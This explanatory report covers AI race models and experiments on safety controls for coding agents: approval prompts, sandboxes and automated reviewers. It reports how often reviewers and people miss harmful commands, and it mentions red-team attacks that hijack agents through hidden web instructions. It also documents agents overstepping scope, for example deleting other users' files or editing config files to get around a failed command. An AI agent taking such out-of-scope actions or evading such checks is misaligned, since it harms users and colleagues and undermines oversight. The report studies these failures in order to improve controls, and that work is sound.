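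*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

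Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk reverses at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, explains that firms with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI development, could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market.

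For agents, the corresponding choice is whether engineers work on new features or on a sandbox. In this model, competition's only effect on that choice is to move resources towards speed. Choi and colleagues find two opposing effects because firms in their model can learn from a rival's release. An AGI catastrophe leaves no later period in which firms could use what they learned, so such learning matters more for ordinary products.

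### Whether shared harm prevents a race

Some critics of these arguments point out that an AI catastrophe would hurt developers along with everyone else, so a rational and well-informed developer should have no reason to race. On this view, the main danger is ignorance, because the effects of a new system are hard to predict, so research would help more than penalties.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In a hypothetical example, ten firms compete for a $100bn prize. Whoever wins, there is a 70% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs every firm $50bn. The expected value of winning is $30bn − $35bn, or −$5bn, so each firm would prefer that nobody won. But a firm that drops out still faces an expected loss of $35bn if its rivals continue. Staying in gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning,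 which is worth $3bn and reduces its expected loss to $32bn.

This reasoning assumes that one firm's leaving doesn't change the risk. If leaving lowered the chance of catastrophe below 64%, it would be the better choice. The objection is therefore stronger for a leading developer whose restraint would meaningfully reduce the risk than for one of many similar firms.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning. According to Qi, the company dropped a commitment in February 2026 to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The argument has therefore influenced at least one developer's stated policy, though it may be wrong and may not have been the only reason for the change.

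*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the winner takes nearly everything. It describes a "suicide region" where firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Well-designed liability can still deter them, because a firm that releases an unsafe system can't rule out a disaster that falls short of ending everything and leaves it having to pay damages.

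Shared harm does restrain firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what that research can make safe, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms are equally advanced and only slightly ahead of safety research, the fear of losing their own profits is enough to make both pause. If they are far ahead, both race, probably because safety research would take so long to catch up that a pause would cost a great deal of profit. Firms that also counted some of the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

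*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises further results from the same model, by Fudenberg and Koh. Firms can race permanently if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. They also find it harder to slow down together if they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about other teams increases the danger. The results probably differ because firms that meet repeatedly can use information to check that a rival is also holding back, while teams in a single race can use it only to judge how much risk they need to take to win.

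Shared harm can therefore prevent a race, but only if the risk is high enough, each firm's restraint makes a difference, and the prize for winning is not too large. Ignorance is a separate problem, since most of these models produce a race even among firms that know the risk.

Unlike a shared catastrophe, an ordinary agent accident, such as a leak of the shop's customer database, does little or no harm to rival developers. The developer can't argue that the leak would have happened anyway, because its own sandbox might have stopped it. Its reason to hurry is the business it would lose by waiting, as in the $10m example.

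### Model providers and the firms that use them

Competition can also encourage safety when safer products win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of Tsoy's economic model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly.

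The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately, and each firm can add safety training of its own. Finally, the firms compete for customers. For each unit a firm sells, the accident cost that training can reduce is

*b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *n* and *k* are the amounts of safety data used by the provider and the firm, and *b* is the size of the penalty for errors. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's own task, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces errors.

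Each firm does enough training to reach a target level of safety, so it adds less if the provider supplies more. The firms' target is higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from competitors, and those sales are only a transfer within the industry. A developer hurries in the $10m example for a similar reason, since being early wins customers from competitors.

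Firms can choose more safety than would maximise industry profit and still choose less than society needs. With five firms whose products are partial substitutes, halfway between unrelated and identical, and *β* equal to 1, the firms' safety target is about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit, but about 3% below the level that maximises the combined gains of firms and consumers. Those combined gains do not account for direct harm to consumers for which the firms do not pay.

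The provider has a weaker incentive. Its training can be very valuable because it benefits every firm at once, but the provider receives only part of that value through its fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and negotiates half of each firm's gain, *ρ* is 0.5, and the firms are still adding training of their own. The provider then uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would be better off if they all paid for more training, but each negotiates alone.

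Making the provider legally responsible doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and everyone's safety spending stays the same. Adding new liability makes preventing accidents more valuable but also makes the whole business less profitable, so it increases safety spending only if training can prevent enough of the accidents.

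Tsoy's model covers safety training and ordinary errors such as toxic or unqualified answers. It doesn't cover sandboxes or catastrophes, and it assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful. The provider's problem could still apply to agents, because a company that builds a good sandbox for all its business customers may be unable to charge them for the sandbox's full value.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

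A government might set a minimum safety level for the firms that sell the final product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make the product less safe. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer invests in a technology's performance and safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular market and improves both further. The two share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety.

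In the basic example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*<sup>2</sup>. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5. The developer receives 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The developer can now stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer would then receive 0.2 in revenue and spend nothing, which leaves it with more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and the law lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

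In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. With a lower minimum, it isn't worthwhile for the developer to stop investing, and a minimum slightly above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire whenever costs have this general form and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate how they share revenue doesn't prevent this. In their model, a rule that applies only to the general-purpose developer never backfires.

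Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without a law, each would be tempted to invest less than this and rely on the other. The law serves as a binding agreement, which the two rivals in the release example lacked.

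Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfiring effect. A minimum below the firms' own target changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment, although a very strict rule may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses a simpler cost formula and leaves out competition and detailed bargaining between the companies.

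The results also differ because the downstream firms respond differently when the upstream firm invests less in safety. Without regulation, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' example adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. If the developer cuts its investment by 0.1, the final product is 0.1 less safe and the developer loses revenue. A legal minimum removes that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms already make up the difference because they aim for a fixed total, so a weak rule gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

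The risk that controls on agents will backfire therefore depends on how deployers respond to the controls they receive. A deployer behaves like Laufer and colleagues' specialist if it requires the same approval steps for every coding agent, however good the agent's sandbox, and more like one of Tsoy's firms if it adds only the protection the agent lacks.

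## Experiments on racing and on approving actions

Race models assume that firms work out their best move, and most models of controls assume that a control works as designed. Experiments can test both assumptions, though only on a small scale. One experiment put pairs of strangers into a simulated technology race. Several others measured how often a person or an automated reviewer stops an agent's harmful action. That rate affects incentives because a developer gains little from an approval step that prevents few accidents.

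### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each player acted as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

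Choosing Unsafe also paid more within each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned one unit of experimental money (worth £0.02), and if both chose Unsafe, each earned two. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players got 50 each.

Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

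In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60%, two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 27 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with a 6.7% chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 units. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player can expect about 99. A rival who also chooses Unsafe once draws level again, so players have an incentive both to take a shortcut and to copy one.

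### What the players did

The results supported neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. The group with a 10% maximum risk, which they added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe more often, at 64%.

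The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the main predictions had failed. They come from 2,888 later-round decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (*e*<sup>0.6</sup>, from a coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

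That estimate is for a player in an average race position whose own last move was Safe. The preregistered form of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, produces a smaller odds ratio of about 1.3 that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead in one version of the full model. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the version that left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of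 the race.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. It also omits most of what makes a developer's decision difficult:

- A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no external cost.
- The players were individuals competing for £2, without a company's lawyers, customers or reputation.
- Nobody could retrofit. An Unsafe move counted towards the final risk whatever the player did later, although further Safe moves diluted it.
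- Setbacks came only at the end, so nobody could wait and learn from a rival's accident, as firms can in Choi and colleagues' model.

The game therefore supports a fairly narrow claim: people who see a rival take a shortcut are somewhat more likely to take one themselves.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment on approval steps comes from Anthropic, which reported it in August 2026 when it made automated review the default for many Claude Code users. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

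The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, given the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%. The overlap between them follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

For these commands, at least, adding a human approval step to automated review would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

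Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's detection rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

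The testers were probably less careful in some respects because they had no files, customers or jobs at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more attentive. A programmer working on a live payment system might catch far more than 13.6%, but the experiment gives no good way to estimate how much more.

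Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, designed the reviewer and argues that fewer interruptions let customers get more work done. It doesn't report how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of commands that the reviewer missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

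Outside companies ran some of Anthropic's other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents through malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the protection.

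### When people catch more

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

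The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 60% for the group that approved each action (20 percentage points more) and roughly 54% for automated review (14.5 points more). The gap between the last two is too small to rank them, and it differs greatly from the gap in Anthropic's experiment.

Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, more than a third of them for excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary prompts. Yan's participants had also practised on examples, and their prompts described everyday consequences instead of technical commands. The automated reviewers were also different systems. The comparison suggests that human approval is more useful when requests are rare and easy to understand, although no experiment has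 isolated the effect of either factor.

Standing rules mostly postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 at the time. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person but did not reliably reduce the total time spent on permissions. A developer that offers customizable permission gates may therefore still rely on the user's attention when a prompt appears.

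Programmers may also fail to notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily found faults that made a visible check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. The experiment tested how people review finished work, not how they approve commands. But in the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they approved commands without examining them, and one said they checked an AI system's work at first but left it alone once it seemed to be doing well.

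### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's automated reviewer and found a miss rate very different from Anthropic's. The test gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old code branches. An answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change in each case. The agent attempted 142 actions outside the key, and 115 of them went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. The reviewer also blocked about 20% of the permitted actions.

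The figure is high partly because it includes edits to files inside the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. In the test environment, some of those files controlled the jobs and stored objects, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the file instead. Those edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 actions it did examine, or 70%.

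A larger reason for the gap is that the tests defined harmful actions differently. Anthropic's experiment used commands that were obviously dangerous. Its earlier test, in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions, used real cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. In Ji and colleagues' test, an action counted as harmful if it touched the wrong item among several similar ones. Cancelling a colleague's job looks the same as cancelling the user's own except for a name or number. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

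Later work shows how much these results depend on the definition of "out of scope". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Their reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 actions concerned broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentioned ownership, so the reviewer let the agent delete someone else's.

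Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could change and where. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell sharply, and the reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these instructions, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

| Test of automated review | What counts as a harmful action | Missed |
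|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | A clearly dangerous command | 11% of 1,053 |
| Anthropic's internal cases | A real action that someone refused or later flagged | 17% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | A change to an item outside the answer key | 70% of 91 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same, including unreviewed file edits | 81% of 142 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, original requests | A change to an item outside the answer key | 67% of 24 |
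| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, rules stated | The same | 8% of 24 |

The Claude Code samples in the last two rows are very small, and the reviewer's decisions varied between runs. Of the same 24 actions, it missed 13 (54%) in the first run, 10 in the second and 16 (67%, the figure in the table) in the third. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas real users would have to think of the right limits themselves.

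A more capable reviewing model didn't solve the problem of missed out-of-scope actions. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 with the stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the detailed check and the software treats a refusal as a block. A developer that waits for better models before adding automated review will therefore still need a way to find out what the user meant to allow.

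The user already has that information, which gives human approval an advantage that Anthropic's experiment could not show. A person who asked for "my old jobs" to be cancelled may recognise a colleague's job if they read the list. When Anthropic introduced automated review, it acknowledged that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Ji and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested only automated reviewers, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes a tired user would catch.

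### What a weak approval step is worth to a developer

The hypothetical example from the single-developer models can be used to estimate the monetary value of these detection rates. In that example, an agent without a sandbox had a 10% chance each year of causing a $1,000m accident, an expected annual loss of $100m. Suppose that every such accident begins with one command that an approval step could stop, and that providing this step costs the developer $10m a year, mostly in sales lost to products that users find less irritating.

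| Dangerous commands stopped | Expected loss avoided per year | Share of the loss the developer must bear for the step to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as with testers after 50 prompts | $5m | Never pays |
| 13.6%, as with testers overall | $13.6m | 74% |
| 60%, as with Yan's participants | $60m | 17% |
| 89%, as with automated review of obvious dangers | $89m | 11% |

At a detection rate of 5%, even a developer that paid for all the harm would drop the approval step and spend the money on something else. Removing approval prompts is therefore not in itself a sign of bad incentives. Detection also declines with use, so a developer that ran a short trial before release and measured 17% detection in the first hour would overestimate the protection its regular customers get.

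But a weak approval step can still be worth providing for the developer if it shifts blame to the user. Suppose the developer bears 30% of the loss without prompts but only 15% with them, because customers and courts hold the user responsible for clicking "approve". A step that stops 5% of dangerous commands then lowers the developer's expected loss from $30m to about $14m, saving it more than the $10m the step costs. Society as a whole spends that $10m to avoid only $5m of harm. The developer also has half as much reason to improve the step, since it bears half as much of each remaining loss.

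Replacing the user's click with the developer's own reviewer could reverse that shift, because the developer's system would make the decision. If the developer's share returned to 30%, its expected loss would be $3.3m with a reviewer that stopped 89% of dangerous commands. With a reviewer that missed 81%, the loss would be about $24m, and the developer would do better to keep the prompts, even though hardly anyone reads them. Its choice would depend on whether its customers' accidents mostly come from obviously dangerous commands or from ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target.

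## Usage records from one coding agent

Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. The records cover approval prompts, a sandbox and automated review, so readers can roughly estimate the drawbacks and benefits of each control. Anthropic sells the agent and chose which figures to release. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have published a few comparable figures for their own agents.

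### The order in which the controls arrived

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask for approval before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. After users developed approval fatigue, Anthropic added a sandbox that users could switch on to run commands inside it without prompts.

Automated review followed in March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers. Business and API customers were to follow within days. It became the default for several plans on August 14. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. That version was out by September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it.

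| Date | Control | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Approval prompts | Every user |
| Before March 2026 | Sandbox | Users who switched it on |
| March 2026 | Automated review | Team customers who switched it on, then other business customers |
| August 14, 2026 | Automated review by default | New sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| By September 28, 2026 | Automated review by default | New interactive sessions on every plan |

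Manual approval is still the default for organisations whose accounts Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present. When such a script runs, an action that needs approval fails unless the user has allowed it in advance.

Anthropic added two of the three controls after releasing the agent, which fits the claim that developers add controls late. But both removed interruptions caused by the first, so Anthropic had a product reason as well as a safety reason to build them.

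### What users did with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which means refusals had fallen from about one prompt in 14 to one in 33.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it examined in a sample of the company's own use. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, since every tester saw a command they should have refused. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the people who still approved actions by hand after March may have differed from those who switched to automated review.

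Claude Code can also write a plan of its work and ask the user to accept it. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. They clearly read the plans, but many rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, because a programmer can dislike a plan's design but has little to disagree with in a command to run a test. Still, the difference suggests that users give more attention to one question about the whole task than to dozens about its steps. Yan's participants similarly did better with a few plainly worded requests.

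Many users reduced the number of prompts themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules it described were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% of users had bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

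A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Anthropic advises people to do this only in an isolated environment, where it can be a sensible choice, but doesn't report how many follow the advice. If the bypassed sessions were as dangerous as the rest and had no other protection, a prompt that stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions where it appeared would stop only about 10% overall.

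According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of their sessions. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They have shifted from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent during the task. Anthropic's engineers warn that this works only if the user is skilled and attentive enough to notice the agent going wrong, and that it becomes harder when someone runs many agents at once.

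### Fewer interruptions and longer runs

Anthropic measured an 84% reduction in approval prompts with its sandbox. At that rate, a programmer would see eight prompts instead of 50. The remaining prompts might also be more effective, since Anthropic's testers caught more of the dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts, but no experiment has combined sandboxing with approval prompts to test this.

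Cursor reports a smaller reduction. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two percentages aren't a fair comparison of the sandboxes, because the companies measured different things and their agents started with different rules. Both companies had the same motive, which Cursor describes in *Agent Sandboxing* as keeping its existing level of security while asking users fewer questions.

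Automated review reduces interruptions even further. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. This is consistent with their sample of 10,000 actions, in which automated review reduced 720 possible interruptions to three. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed, relied on automated review.

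Developers have more reason to replace approval prompts if customers value having fewer interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of proposed code changes for him to review.

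Before Anthropic released automated review, Zhou had begun building a substitute at Nuro. It sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved routine actions (about 90% of the total) and passed sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company thought skipping the checks was too dangerous. Nuro's use of its own engineers' time is better evidence that it wanted the control than a satisfied quotation would be, although Anthropic picked this customer and others may care less.

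A second customer's figures are less convincing. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an action that the reviewer had blocked. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate in Anthropic's internal test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Judging whether the reviewer prevented any harm would require knowing what the blocked actions were.

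### Who needs containment to get autonomy

The commercial argument for containment is that it helps developers sell autonomous agents, since a customer will let an agent work alone for hours if it can't do much damage. Anthropic makes this argument for both its sandbox and its virtual machines. It also supplies a ready-made isolated environment for Claude Code so that the agent can run without approval for each action.

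However, a user can also avoid interruptions simply by bypassing the checks, as happened in a quarter of sessions. Containment and automated review therefore bring new business only from customers, such as Nuro, who would refuse to run an unrestricted agent. For a programmer who already bypasses the checks, a good control makes the work safer but no faster, and much of the added safety benefits the programmer's employer and third parties.

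Gusto had both kinds of user. Anthropic says engineers there drifted towards bypassing the checks because they were tired of the prompts. An employer like Gusto may value the checks more than its programmers do, because the employer loses the data or the customers after an accident. The employer can act on that preference because Claude Code lets administrators set one default for the whole organisation. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used this setting to make automated review the default for all 550 employees.

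Customers also kept some human approval where other people were involved. Vorwerck reports that Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent, and that an engineering manager at Garner Health configured the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. These users were protecting colleagues and contacts they would have to deal with afterwards, whereas people running agents have no such relationship with strangers whose records are in a database.

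### Whether automated review makes programmers more productive

Anthropic reports that users of automated review submit 25% more pull requests. That would be a large private return on a safety control if the control caused all of the difference. But customers chose whether to adopt it, and that choice could account for the whole difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 150 programmers submit ten pull requests a week and another 150 submit five. Automated review has no effect on anyone's output, but two-thirds of the busier group adopt it and only one-third of the other group do. The 150 adopters then average 8.3 pull requests a week, 25% more than the 6.7 averaged by the 150 non-adopters.

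This kind of selection is plausible. Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom, so they are probably quicker to adopt a feature that reduces approval prompts, and they may already have produced more code. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output. The second comparison would remove fixed differences between people, but not the effect of better models released in the meantime or of a busy period that led someone to try the feature.

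Selection could also hide part of the effect, because some non-adopters presumably bypassed all the checks and worked without interruptions. Including them in the comparison group would make automated review look less productive than it is compared with manual approval.

Pull requests can increase without a matching increase in useful work. Agents may split a job into more pieces, and colleagues still have to review each one. The Next Web, discussing OpenAI's figures for its own employees, reports a warning that faster code generation may just lengthen testing and verification. In several of the customers' examples, agents leave finished pull requests for a person to check in the morning, so people later spend part of the time they saved on prompts reviewing the work.

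Automated review became the default for Team customers in August but remained optional for enterprise customers at first, which offered a way to test whether it raises output. If it does, pull requests should have risen more among Team customers than among enterprise customers in the weeks before the enterprise default also changed. The 25% figure dates from before the August switch, so it can't include that comparison. For now, the figure is a reasonable sign that automated review doesn't badly slow people down, but weak evidence of how much it speeds them up.

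### Harm in real sessions

The private return would matter less for safety if the replacement for human approval let through more accidents. To check whether it did, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

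Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

These figures are closer to real risk than results from an experiment with a planted command, but they cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged sessions with automated review 2.6 times as often as sessions without it, both groups would have the same rate of serious harm across all their sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

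Users may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches from automated review to checking each action himself when the agent is changing live infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in sessions with manual approval, even if a careful person catches more of them than the automated reviewer does. The result makes it unlikely that automated review caused a large increase in serious accidents, but it doesn't show that automated review is safer than manual approval for the same task.

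Outside researchers have defeated automated review, so it can't guarantee safety either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What isolation cost

Claude Code's sandbox slows the agent very little because it uses security features already built into macOS and Linux. Its main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance" because users must configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

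Some of Anthropic's choices reduce this burden but weaken protection. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to run them instead. When a command fails because of sandbox restrictions, the agent may also ask to run it outside the sandbox. These exceptions let people keep working, but a company that enables the sandbox can't assume every command runs inside it.

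Stronger isolation caused larger problems in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine so that start-up failures would not disable the whole product. Its engineers judged the loss of security minimal because the code the agent executes still runs inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved the connectors that link the agent to other programs on the same computer out of the virtual machine. Inside it, connectors were hard to audit and sometimes broke after updates, and some could not reach the local databases they needed. Administrators now have to decide which connectors to trust, so part of the security work has passed from Anthropic to its customers.

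Corporate security software can't see inside the virtual machine, a problem Anthropic has only partly solved. Administrators can collect the agent's activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Better isolation could therefore deter companies whose rules require live monitoring from buying the product.

Isolation can also make an agent perform worse until the developer adapts it. When the sandbox blocked a command, Cursor's agents often repeated it without asking for wider permission. Betts and colleagues changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible, and performance on their internal tests improved significantly. For isolation on Macs, they had also rejected virtual machines because the machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers because they could run only Linux programs.

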